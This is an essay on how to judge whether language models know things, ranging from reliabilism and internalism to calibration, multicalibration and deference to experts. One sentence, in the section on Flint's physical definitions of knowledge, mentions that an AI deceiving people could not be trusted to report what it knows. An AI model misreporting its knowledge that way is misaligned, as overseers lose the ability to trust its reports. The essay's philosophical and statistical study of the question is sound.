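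Laurence BonJour objected to simple reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance about certain matters. Norman has no evidence that such powers exist, or that he has one. One day he comes to believe, for no reason he could give, that the president is in New York, and he is right. Simple reliabilism counts this belief as justified. BonJour thought it was irrational, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch. Reliabilists can reply that Norman has ordinary evidence against clairvoyance and is ignoring it. On this amended view, a reliable process justifies a belief only if the believer has no good reason to distrust the process.

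Suppose a model that is right about nearly every capital city is asked for the capital of Burkina Faso and answers "Ouagadougou". Asked how it knows, it cites an atlas that does not exist. A simple reliabilist would say the belief is justified because the model's recall is reliable, and would treat the invented atlas as irrelevant. An internalist would compare the model to Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, because it cannot consult the training text that produced the answer and the reason it offers is false.

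Internalists also have to explain how people know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, since most can't remember where they learned it. One internalist answer is that people have good reason to trust their memory in general. A model could have a similar reason. If a developer accurately tells the model in its input that it gets 98% of capitals right, the model gains a reason it can cite, although its recall does not improve. A model's training text may also include reports that language models invent facts, and on the amended form of reliabilism these reports could count against some of its answers.

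*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) considers models that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. It applies Ernest Sosa's distinction between a performance that is merely accurate and one that is apt, meaning that it succeeds through competence. An archer's shot is accurate but not apt if it hits the target only because a gust of wind corrected it. The paper treats such a model's success as similar luck, since the model has not shown the features of genuine skill.

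But a wrong explanation is weak evidence that an answer was lucky. An archer may have false theories about how she aims and still hit the target through skill. Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which needs only an apt belief, from "reflective" knowledge, which also needs a good perspective on one's own competence. The model that recalls capitals could have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. Asking it about many more capitals would be a better test of whether its answers are lucky than asking it to explain one.

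Internalism requires reasons that the believer can access, which is different from assessing a model from inside. A model may be unable to access or report much of what an evaluator reads from its activations. If a probe finds a signal that separates the model's correct answers from its errors, the evaluator gains a reason to trust some of the answers, but the model gains one only if it can also use the signal.

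### What the evaluator has to supply

Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019. Suppose a developer finished training a model in 2018 and has not changed it since. Given the same question about Burundi's capital in 2018 and in 2020, the model would compute the same activations, and its most probable answer would be "Bujumbura" both times. In 2018 the model could have known the answer, but by 2020 the answer was false and so could not be knowledge, even though nothing inside the model was different.

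Activations alone therefore cannot establish that a model knows something about the world. An evaluator has to establish independently whether the claim is true. This also holds for timeless claims such as those of arithmetic, because a state that marks a sum as correct doesn't show that the sum is correct. The exception is a claim about the model's own activations, which an evaluator can check directly by reading them.

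Reliability depends on outside facts too, because it is a measure of how often a process arrives at the truth. It also depends on which cases the evaluator counts. Suppose a model gets 98% of capitals right, but only 60% of those that have changed their names. It correctly answers that the capital of Kazakhstan is Astana, a city that has been renamed several times. The process that produced this answer is 98% or 60% reliable, depending on whether the evaluator counts all capitals or only the renamed ones. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilists have no agreed solution.

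Evidence from inside the model can help with this choice by showing how the model reaches its answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of horses. Researchers later found that it was responding to a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test results did not reveal the problem. An evaluator who knows this would not expect the classifier's high success rate on watermarked pictures to hold for pictures of horses in general.

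Sometimes no evaluator knows the right answer, as when a model recommends one of several plans and nobody will ever learn how the others would have turned out. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) adapts a notion of warrant from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga to such cases. Warrant here is a property of a recommendation, comes in degrees and is distinct from truth. A recommendation has more warrant if it would still be supported under a wider range of reasonable changes to the situation. For example, advice to move a picnic indoors has more warrant if it applies for any number of guests and any plausible wind than if it depends on having exactly twelve guests and a light breeze.

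The method reduces what the evaluator needs to know, but someone still has to decide which changes are reasonable and what counts as support. If the only test of support were whether the model keeps giving the same advice, a model that consistently repeated a common mistake would score well.

### Definitions written for language models

Researchers have often required little of a model before saying that it knows something. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) cites a 2019 definition under which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence stating that fact, such as "The capital of Austria is ___". The paper adapts five philosophical definitions to language models, and each requires more than a correct answer.

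| Definition | What the model needs | What an evaluator has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True belief | It believes a true claim along with what follows from it | The truth, and the model's answers to related questions |
| Justified true belief | Its true belief also has a justification | The truth, and what supports the belief |
| Knowledge as a basic state | It is in a state of knowing, which has no simpler parts | Which claims the model has in that state |
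| Intellectual virtue | Its true belief comes from a good intellectual ability | The truth, and how the model reached the answer |
| Predictive accuracy | What it accepts leads to correct predictions | The predictions, and what actually happens |

The true-belief definition requires more than a correct answer. A model that names Vienna as Austria's capital but denies that Austria's capital is on the Danube would not meet it, because the model doesn't accept what follows from its answer and the obvious fact that Vienna is on the Danube. An evaluator needs only the model's outputs and a list of true answers to apply this definition. The justification and virtue definitions are harder to test from outside, since they depend on where an answer came from.

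Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is a basic state of mind, so an evaluator who reads activations could try to look for that state directly. But he also holds that only truths can be known, so being in this state depends partly on the world. To train a probe to find it, researchers would first have to label examples as known or not known, which would require some other test of knowledge.

For the same paper, 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists answered a survey about which definitions they preferred and whether language models can be said to know things. Their answers can show how professionals use the word "know", but they can't establish that a model meets any of the definitions.

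*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests one condition for knowledge, belief, by measuring how a model's confidence responds to evidence. In Bayesian terms, learning evidence E should change a believer's credence in a hypothesis H from P(H) to P(H | E). If E is irrelevant to H, the two are equal and the credence should not change. The models were confident and accurate when they received true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence and accuracy.

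The drop in confidence does not prove that the models had no beliefs. People usually mention things for a reason, so a reader who sees an apparently pointless sentence next to a question may wonder whether the question is harder than it looks. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence against the claim that the models had knowledge. If an irrelevant remark can turn a right answer into a wrong one, the right answer depended on the remark's absence, which is close to the kind of luck in Gettier's cases.

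### Libraries and librarians

Some recent writers think this approach credits models with too much or too little. Krzanowski (2026) rejects the attribution of justified true belief to language models, and distinguishes statistical correlations in language from authentic human epistemic agency. Mugleston, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models*, argue that models perform as they do only because they hold a compressed representation that can generate new text, and that "knowledge" is the best term for it. Their disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge", since a system with no agency could still hold a compressed representation.

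*The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs but still judges their outputs as claims to knowledge. A model that writes that Paris is the capital of France has made such a claim, whatever is happening inside it. If a model has no tracking data and writes that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, its claim is unjustified. This standard is practical for users, who need to know whether to wait in for the parcel. It also depends on outside evidence, because someone has to check whether the model's input included the tracking data.

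A library contains a great deal of information, but we would normally say that the librarian knows things and the library doesn't. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine what they call "bibliotechnism", the view that language models are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

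Lederman and Mahowald answer, on the bibliotechnist's behalf, the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because of its causal link to an author who meant him, even if the machine made the copy by accident. New sentences can inherit their meaning in a similar way. Suppose a program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", swaps in another name at random, and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it has a meaning because the program copied the name and preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence. Language models do this in a more complicated way, by reproducing whatever makes their training text intelligible.

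Lederman and Mahowald find a harder problem in names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a name for the person and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who defended the third estate in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the training data probably contains no such use of it for the model to copy.

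A bibliotechnist could say that the name "Marion Starlight" gets its reference from a person, such as the user who wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt. They think the bibliotechnist would do better to say that the reader gives the name its meaning. But a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has drawn in sand, and those words mean nothing. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. On an interpretationist view of the mind, a good explanation of this kind is evidence that the model has the intention.

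The explanation assumes that the model had chosen Robespierre before it started writing. It may instead have started with an unspecified revolutionary and narrowed the description sentence by sentence. Researchers could test this by stopping the text after the first sentence, running the model many times from there and asking each time who Marion is. If some answers were Robespierre and others Danton, the first sentence did not express an intention to refer to either.

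Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only part of a claim to knowledge, because a librarian can have beliefs and intentions and still be wrong about the French Revolution, or be right by luck.

### Attempts to define knowledge physically

The library comparison assumes that we can already tell a knower from a store of information. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, tries to draw the distinction using physics alone. Flint asks what would make it true that knowledge is accumulating in one region of a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Flint wants an answer that doesn't take "agent" or "computer" for granted, partly because an AI that is deceiving people can't be trusted to report what it knows. Flint tries four definitions and finds a counterexample to each.

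The simplest account of knowledge is based on resemblance. A region gains knowledge if it comes to look more like its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does when someone draws a map on it. But a map stored in a computer's memory is just as good, even though the pattern of charges there looks nothing like a coastline.

Flint next considers mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. If H is the uncertainty about a state, in bits, the mutual information between a region R and its environment E is

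I(R; E) = H(R) + H(E) − H(R, E).

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, and nothing else about the environment is uncertain. That uncertainty amounts to three bits. If a computer's memory always records the exact place, it shares three bits with the environment. If the memory only narrows the object down to two places, it shares two bits. The form of the record doesn't matter, so this definition handles the digital map. Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light from the Earth constantly alters the rock's surface at the subatomic level, so the rock shares an enormous amount of information with human affairs but knows nothing about them.

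Flint then restricts the definition to systems with a digital layer, whose high-level states, like the ones and zeros in a computer, can be predicted without knowing the physical details beneath them. This excludes the rock, but it also implies that a computer that merely records everything it observes gains more knowledge than a person who builds a working model from the observations but forgets the observations themselves.

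The last attempt defines knowledge by its effect on action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) describes a test with two computer-driven go-karts. One uses a camera to plan each turn, and the other drives straight until it bumps into a wall. Just as they enter a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the turn with a left one. Suppose the planning kart normally takes the left turn in ten seconds but needs fourteen after the switch because it had committed to going right, while the bumping kart needs twenty seconds in either case. The four lost seconds are a sign of the planning kart's knowledge, and the bumping kart shows none. Adding a hard drive that records everything would not change the bumping kart's result.

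Flint's counterexample is a ship whose crew accurately maps a coastline before the ship sinks. Nobody acts on the map, so the test detects no knowledge, though anyone who had gone aboard would have seen that there was some. The test also gives false positives. A kart that loses a wheel on the first course will do worse on every other course than if it had started there undamaged, so the definition, taken literally, counts the missing wheel as knowledge.

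Commenters on these posts suggest some repairs. Under the go-kart post, johnswentworth proposes treating a lack of information as a limit on choice. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way, and a note identifying the iron removes that limit. This proposal also helps with the sunken ship, because the map made it possible for the crew to steer differently along different coasts, whether or not they lived to do it. Charlie Steiner replies that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to people nearby, so a definition of knowledge has to depend on who might read them.

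In a reply to Flint's opening post, another commenter, duck_master, accepts that the rock has knowledge if we describe it at the quantum level. Flint answers that the purpose was to learn what a particular AI can act on. A robot vacuum cleaner that has only stored videos of people is less worrying than one that has worked out human psychology, even though the videos may contain everything needed to work it out.

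### Storing information and being able to use it

The vacuum cleaner case depends on the difference between storing information and being able to use it. This difference is clearest in arithmetic. duck_master gives the example of not knowing what 384,384 × 20,201 was before using a calculator. The two numbers already determine the product, 7,764,941,184, so the calculator added no information in the sense of mutual information, but it did the computation that made the answer available.

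That suggests measuring usable information by how easily it can be extracted. Chloe Thompson, another commenter, proposed comparing the length of the shortest computer program that produces a fact with the length of the shortest program that produces it from the object being examined. By this measure, a map contains a fact if it makes the program much shorter. Thompson then noticed that the measure ignores how long the program takes to run. This matters for an encrypted map, because a short program could try every possible key until a coastline appeared, but it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

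Flint adds that simplicity is not enough either. Marks on a piece of wood that record the moon's path over many nights are very simple to read, but a textbook on Newtonian mechanics lets its reader do far more, even if it is in a complicated file format. How usable information is depends on the reader's abilities and goals.

At least two parties can use the information in a language model's activations: an evaluator and the model's own later layers, which turn those activations into text. An evaluator may extract correct answers from the activations with a probe, and researchers call these answers "hidden knowledge" when the probe reveals them better than the model's outputs do. Information that is easy for the evaluator to use can be useless to the later layers, and vice versa, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein treat "use" by the model as a separate criterion for belief.

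Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing what changes. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been relying on that information.

Budding bases an account of knowledge on this kind of dependence, using Martin Davies's notion of *tacit knowledge*. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down inside it and the system looks it up. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, so a network that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. Tacit knowledge lies between the two, and a system has it if the rule describes a structure inside the system that causes the behaviour,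 but is not written down there. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions, but Budding argues that language models can.

Budding's main evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. The model's answers to other questions changed to match. For example, it mentioned the Brandenburg Gate when describing a walk to the tower. A single internal change altered many answers together, as we would expect if those answers had a common cause.

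Budding acknowledges that some philosophers object to calling such a structure "knowledge", and the experiment gives them another reason to object. After the edit, the model's answers still depended on an internal structure in much the same way, but that structure now placed the Eiffel Tower in the wrong city. The researchers could tell which version was correct only because they already knew where the tower is.

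## The mathematics of calibration and whose information it depends on

Whether a model's probabilities count as calibrated also depends on what the evaluator knows. Two evaluators who know different things can look at the same probabilities and the same record of right and wrong answers, reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is calibrated, and both be correct.

### Calibration relative to information

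Let S be the probability that a model gives to its own answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score S is calibrated for Y if

E[Y | S] = S.

The left-hand side is the average of Y over all answers with the same S, so the equation requires 70% of the answers given 0.7 to be right. Now suppose that an evaluator has some further information, G, about each answer. The score is calibrated relative to G if

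E[Y | S, G] = S.

For example, a model that answers 100 questions, gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, and gets 70 right is calibrated. But an evaluator who can see the subject of each question finds that 45 of the 50 history answers are right and only 25 of the 50 chemistry answers are. Every answer has S = 0.7, but E[Y | S, G] is 0.9 for history and 0.5 for chemistry, so the model isn't calibrated relative to the subject.

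Extra information always makes the requirement stricter. If 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are right in each subject, then 70% are right overall, but the example shows that the reverse can fail. In the extreme case where G includes the right answers themselves, E[Y | S, G] is just Y. Only probabilities of 0 and 1 can then pass, so even a sensible forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin would fail.

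A finding of miscalibration therefore counts against a model only if the information in G was available to the model. In *Calibration of probabilistic predictions*, Ziegel (2026) writes that a forecast should aim to approximate the distribution of the outcome given the information available for the prediction. In the example, the model has the text of each question, which normally reveals the subject, so a model that gives 0.7 for every question ignores information it has. If the evaluator had instead split the answers by something absent from the model's input, such as which questions contained a misprint in the original exam paper, the same gap would have shown only that the evaluator had information the model lacked.

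Verma's *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* uses bets to show how calibration depends on the evaluator. A forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and it rains on half of all days. A sceptic who knows nothing else can't profit by betting against these forecasts. A sceptic who knows that it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days can profit by buying bets on rain in summer and selling them in winter. The exam works the same way. If a ticket pays a dollar for a right answer and costs the model's price of 70 cents, an evaluator who sees each question's subject can make $20 by buying all 50 history tickets and selling 50 chemistry tickets, while one who can't see the subjects breaks even.

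Verma concludes that a sceptic's success shows a forecast to be bad, but that a sceptic's failure may only mean the sceptic was badly informed. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* (2026) generalises this to the position that calibration is always relative to a class of tests.

### The Murphy decomposition

The evaluator who sees subjects can forecast 0.9 for history and 0.5 for chemistry. These forecasts have a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.17, against 0.21 for the model's. Both sets of forecasts satisfy E[Y | S] = S, so the difference of 0.04 must come from something else. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to find it by splitting the score into three parts:

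Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability and resolution are computed by grouping the answers by the forecast they received. Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency in its group, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus itself, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster can change it.

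| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: 0.7 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Evaluator: 0.9 for history, 0.5 for chemistry | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The frequency in each of the evaluator's two groups differs from the overall frequency by 0.2, so the evaluator's resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The model has only one group, so its resolution is zero. If we also sort the model's answers by subject, the same 0.04 appears as a reliability error, because 0.7 is 0.2 away from the true frequency in both subjects. Someone who sees only the forecasts would therefore count the 0.04 as missing resolution, while someone who also sees the subject would count it as miscalibration. In general, if S is a calibrated forecast and T = E[Y | S, G] is the best forecast for someone who also knows G, their Brier scores differ by the average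 of (T − S)².

Foster and Hart (2023) give a starker example, in which it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, and only the first shows any sign of knowing the pattern. Resolution is better evidence of knowledge than calibration is, but it isn't enough either. A forecaster who said 0% before each wet day and 100% before each dry one would have as much resolution as the first forecaster, but the worst possible Brier score, 1.

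An evaluator can correct that kind of error without knowing anything about the weather, by recording how often it rains after each forecast and replacing the forecast with that frequency. In the earlier example, it rained on 60% of the days with a 90% forecast and 30% of the days with an 80% forecast. Replacing the forecasts with 60% and 30% removes a reliability error of 0.17 and lowers the Brier score from 0.395 to 0.225. Foster and Hart introduced "calibeating", which achieves this improvement while the forecasts are still coming in, as *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) explains. A published system may therefore be well calibrated because someone corrected its figures. This correction can't add resolution, because cases that had the same forecast before it still share a forecast afterwards.

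### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a result about what a forecaster believes about their own record. This is close to, but not the same as, the claim that rational credences ought to be calibrated, which one might hope to use to infer credences from calibration.

Dawid's forecaster is coherent, meaning that their credences obey the laws of probability and change only by conditioning on new information. Each day, after seeing whether it rained, they give a probability that it will rain tomorrow. Someone picks test days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. The rule might select days with a forecast near 70%, or days that follow a wet day. Let π be the average forecast over the test days so far and p the proportion of them on which it rained. By Dawid's theorem, the forecaster is certain, with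 probability 1, that p − π shrinks to zero as the number of test days grows without limit.

The proof treats the forecaster's errors as winnings in a game. By the forecaster's own credences, the error Y − S has an expected value of zero each day, whatever has happened before. The game is therefore fair, and average winnings in a fair game with bounded stakes tend to zero. The rule for selecting days can't depend on those days' outcomes, because a rule that picked only dry days would make p zero whatever the forecasts were.

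A coherent forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, but the weather would probably refute them within days. Calibration doesn't imply coherence either. Someone who is calibrated only because they always forecast the long-run frequency of rain might hold inconsistent views about everything else. So we can't infer whether a model has coherent credences from whether it is calibrated.

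Dawid thought the theorem counted against coherence as an ideal. Suppose that for years the temperature has been above the forecaster's median estimate on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster has to regard this as an enormous coincidence and carry on forecasting as before, because they were certain from the start that it wouldn't continue. Correcting future forecasts in light of the record would be sensible but incoherent. Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that some set of credences could incorporate its own record and so avoid the problem. Oakes (1985) proved that no such set exists.

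Dawid adds that the dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were a constructed statistical system, because nobody regards such a system as infallible and its users modify or discard it when it fails. Developers can treat a language model the same way. But if they attribute a credence of 0.9 to the model and then adjust its output to 0.6, the new figure reflects their knowledge of the model's record and may no longer be the model's credence.

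The theorem also requires feedback, which a language model usually lacks because nobody tells it which of its answers were right. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that without feedback, a coherent forecaster who regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if the forecaster also regards them as independent.

Suppose a model has credences and is unsure whether its training in chemistry was good or poor. Good training would make 90% of its answers right and poor training 50%, and it considers the two equally likely. Its credence in each answer should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But it should also be certain that its score on a long test will be close to 90% or 50%, not 70%. If the evaluator then finds that half the answers are right, the model was overconfident by 20 percentage points on average, though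 none of its credences was irrational.

Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2021) discusses studies in which only 60% of the opinions that people held with 80% confidence were true. Researchers inferred from these results that people were irrationally overconfident. Dorst objects that this inference needs a general account of how being rational relates to being right, which the studies had not supplied.

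### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can also deliberately achieve calibration without understanding what they are forecasting. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), describe forecasting as a game against Nature, a player who chooses the weather to make the forecaster look bad. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast will then be at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days it was given. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, and Nature can't see the result of the draw before choosing the weather, the forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather.

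One simple method uses only a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose the forecaster uses the figures 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and wants each to be within five points of the actual frequency of rain. So far it has rained on 24 of the 40 days with a 50% forecast, two more than a rate of 55% would give, and on 10 of the 20 days with a 60% forecast, one fewer than that rate would give. The 50% forecast has been too low and the 60% forecast too high, so the forecaster chooses the next forecast at random, picking 50% with probability 1/3 and 60% with probability 2/3.

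If it rains, there is a one-in-three chance of enlarging the two-day error and a two-in-three chance of reducing the one-day error. If it stays dry, there is a one-in-three chance of reducing the two-day error and a two-in-three chance of enlarging the one-day error. Weighted by the size of the errors, these effects cancel whatever the weather, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of days. If no single forecast is good enough, the forecaster can always find a suitable pair, because a forecast of 0% can only be too low and a forecast of 100% can only be too high, so the errors must change direction somewhere between them.

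Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer extended the result from calibration to any statistical test, which they represent as a sceptic's betting strategy. Because of these theorems, a long calibrated record is poor evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. Foster and Hart say the theorems cast doubt on calibration as a criterion. The guarantee doesn't extend to resolution. If the weather alternates between wet and dry days, for example, the method may do no better than forecasting 50% every day.

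A language model that gets no feedback can't use this method, which requires knowing each outcome before making the next forecast. Such a model could still be calibrated by giving every answer the same probability, but only if that probability happened to match its overall accuracy or a developer had adjusted it to match. A change in the mix of questions would then break the match. With 80 chemistry questions and 20 history questions, the model in the exam example would get 58 right while still giving every answer a probability of 0.7. Staying calibrated as the mix changes is therefore a harder test.

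### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Multicalibration makes a requirement of this. Instead of testing calibration over all cases at once, an evaluator lists groups, which may overlap, and tests it within each. As Collina and colleagues define it, a predictor is multicalibrated with error ε if, for every group on the list,

(share of cases in the group) × (expected calibration error within the group) ≤ ε.

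In the exam, history makes up half the cases and the model is off by 0.2 on them, so ε must be at least 0.1. Weighting by size protects small groups poorly. If only five of the 100 questions were about music, and the model gave each answer a probability of 0.7 and got them all wrong, the group's weighted error would be only 0.035.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from a different idea. Nobody can check whether one patient's chance of surviving five years was really 70%, because the patient either survives or doesn't. But if the predictions were the true probabilities, real outcomes would look just like outcomes generated by tossing coins weighted according to the predictions. So a tester receives a case whose outcome is either real or simulated in this way, and outputs 1 or 0. A predictor is outcome-indistinguishable for a set of testers if, for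 each of them,

| Pr(output 1 on a real outcome) − Pr(output 1 on a simulated outcome) | ≤ ε.

One possible tester for the exam outputs 1 when the question is about history and the answer is right. It outputs 1 on 45% of real outcomes but on only 35% of outcomes simulated from the model's forecast of 0.7, so the model fails this test for any ε below 0.1. The evaluator's forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 would pass.

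Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access, and illustrate them with a medical board that is auditing a program for predicting survival.

| Level | What the tester can use | What the medical board could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access | The case and its outcome | Compare survival across kinds of patient |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that case | Check the patients who were given 70% |
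| Oracle access | Also predictions for any other case it chooses | Ask about similar patients who are not in the files |
| Code access | Also the program itself | Read how the program computes its predictions |

The first two levels differ for a predictor that gives 100% to a randomly chosen half of the history answers and 80% to the rest, when 90% of the answers in each half are right. The average prediction for history is correct, so a tester who sees only subjects and outcomes finds no difference between the simulated and real data. A tester who also sees the predictions can look for wrong answers that were given 100%. The simulated data contain none, but in the real data one in ten of the answers given 100% is wrong. Dwork and colleagues show that passing with sample access is equivalent to multicalibration, for suitably matched testers and groups. Passing with no access is equivalent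 to a weaker condition, multi-accuracy, which requires only that the average prediction in each group is right.

Code access to a language model would include its weights and therefore every activation, so only this level uses evidence from inside the model. At all four levels, the tester checks whether the predictions fit the outcomes.

Even a predictor that passes with code access can be far from the truth. Suppose each outcome is fixed in advance but depends on the case through something like a strong cipher, so no feasible computation can distinguish the cases that will turn out 1 from those that will turn out 0. If half the outcomes are 1, a predictor that outputs 50% for every case passes every feasible test, although the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1. Someone with the cipher's key could immediately show that the predictions are wrong. Whether a predictor counts as calibrated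 therefore depends on the evaluator's computing power as well as their information.

More access makes the tests harder to pass. With sample access, a predictor needs to be only moderately more complex than the testers it has to satisfy, however complicated the world is. This isn't always true with oracle access. Dwork and colleagues construct a case where no fast predictor satisfies a collection of fast testers, assuming that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory can't be solved quickly, even with randomness. The testers can use the predictor's answers to easy cases to check its answers to harder ones. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of, for example, the risk scores that courts use should at least be able to query the program. The construction shows that queries can reveal faults that samples would miss, though it doesn't show how often they do in practice.

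These testers see each case in the same form as the predictor does. Verma notes this limit, and Dwork and colleagues discuss what happens when testers have more information. Nearly everyone has a unique genome, but it doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan, so a lender who also knew applicants' incomes might easily find flaws in a predictor that had passed every test on genomes. The developers could then add the new information and resume training. An evaluator with information the model lacks might likewise find flaws that the earlier tests missed.

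Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. For a fixed list of tests, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes four times as many. Collina and colleagues report a 2026 result that multicalibration needs on the order of 1/ε³ examples, so halving the error takes eight times as many. With k possible outcomes instead of two, the exponent becomes k + 1, so with ten outcomes halving the error would take about 2,000 times as much data. They suggest testing only what matters for a decision. If a doctor will either give antibiotics or wait, the predictions need only be right on average among patients whose predictions favour antibiotics, and among those whose predictions favour waiting.

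### When to adopt a model's probability

An evaluator who has a model's probability still has to decide whether to believe it. In 1988 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed a condition for treating someone as an expert. If π stands for the evaluator's credences and P for the expert's, the condition is

π(A | P(A) = t) = t.

If the evaluator learns that the expert's credence in A is 0.7, the evaluator's own credence should also be 0.7. This is the calibration equation with the evaluator's expectations in place of observed frequencies. An evaluator who also has information G needs the stronger condition π(A | P(A) = t, G) = t. For example, someone who knows that an answer is about chemistry shouldn't adopt the model's credence of 0.7 unless that condition holds for chemistry answers.

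Collina and colleagues state the corresponding result for decisions, that if a forecaster is calibrated, someone who sees only the forecasts can do no better than to act as if they were true probabilities. Suppose a ticket on each exam answer costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the answer is correct. Acting on the forecast of 0.7 means buying all 100 tickets, which makes a profit of $10, and no other rule based on the forecast alone would make more. But the evaluator who sees the subjects buys only the history tickets and makes $15.

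Reflection is a stronger condition than Gaifman's. It requires the evaluator to adopt all the expert's opinions on learning what they are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails for a modest expert, meaning one who isn't certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose there are two possibilities, a and b, and the expert's credence in a is 0.7 if a is true and 0.4 if b is true. An evaluator who learns that the expert's credence is 0.7 can deduce that a is true, so their own credence in a should be 1 rather than 0.7.

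Under a popular amendment, the evaluator adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning the same fact. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. An "anti-expert" that always gives a credence of only 0.2 to whichever possibility is true would work out the truth once told its own credences, so the amended rule allows deference to it. Yet if it had to choose between a bet on a and a bet on b, it would always choose the losing one.

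They propose instead that to defer to an expert is to prefer, for any decision at all, that the expert's probabilities settle it and not one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t, on learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the evaluator's own estimate should be at least t:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, so a better expected Brier score alone isn't enough.

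Most experts deserve deference only on some subjects. A post on the forum LessWrong that draws on the same work illustrates *local trust* with a weather forecaster called Alice, whose credence in rain is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Yours is 40%. If you learn that hers is at least 75%, yours should rise to 75%, but if you learn that hers is exactly 75%, yours should be 70%. Alice is slightly overconfident, but you would still do better to let her decide than to decide without her.

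To see why, suppose that when Alice says 75% it rains 70% of the time, and when she says 100% it always rains. Of the days when she is at least 75% confident, she says 100% on one in six. A ticket that pays a dollar if it rains costs 72 cents. With a credence of 40%, you would refuse it. Alice would buy it whenever she was at least 75% confident. She would lose an average of 2 cents on her 75% days and gain 28 cents on her 100% days, for an average gain of 3 cents. You would do better still if you could hear her forecast before deciding, because you would buy only on her 100% days. An evaluator can likewise have good reason to prefer a model's probabilities to their own while knowing how to improve on them.

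None of these conditions requires the expert to have beliefs. Dorst and colleagues count objective chances and a person's evidence as experts. An evaluator can defer to a barometer's reading or a probe's output without thinking that it is anyone's credence.

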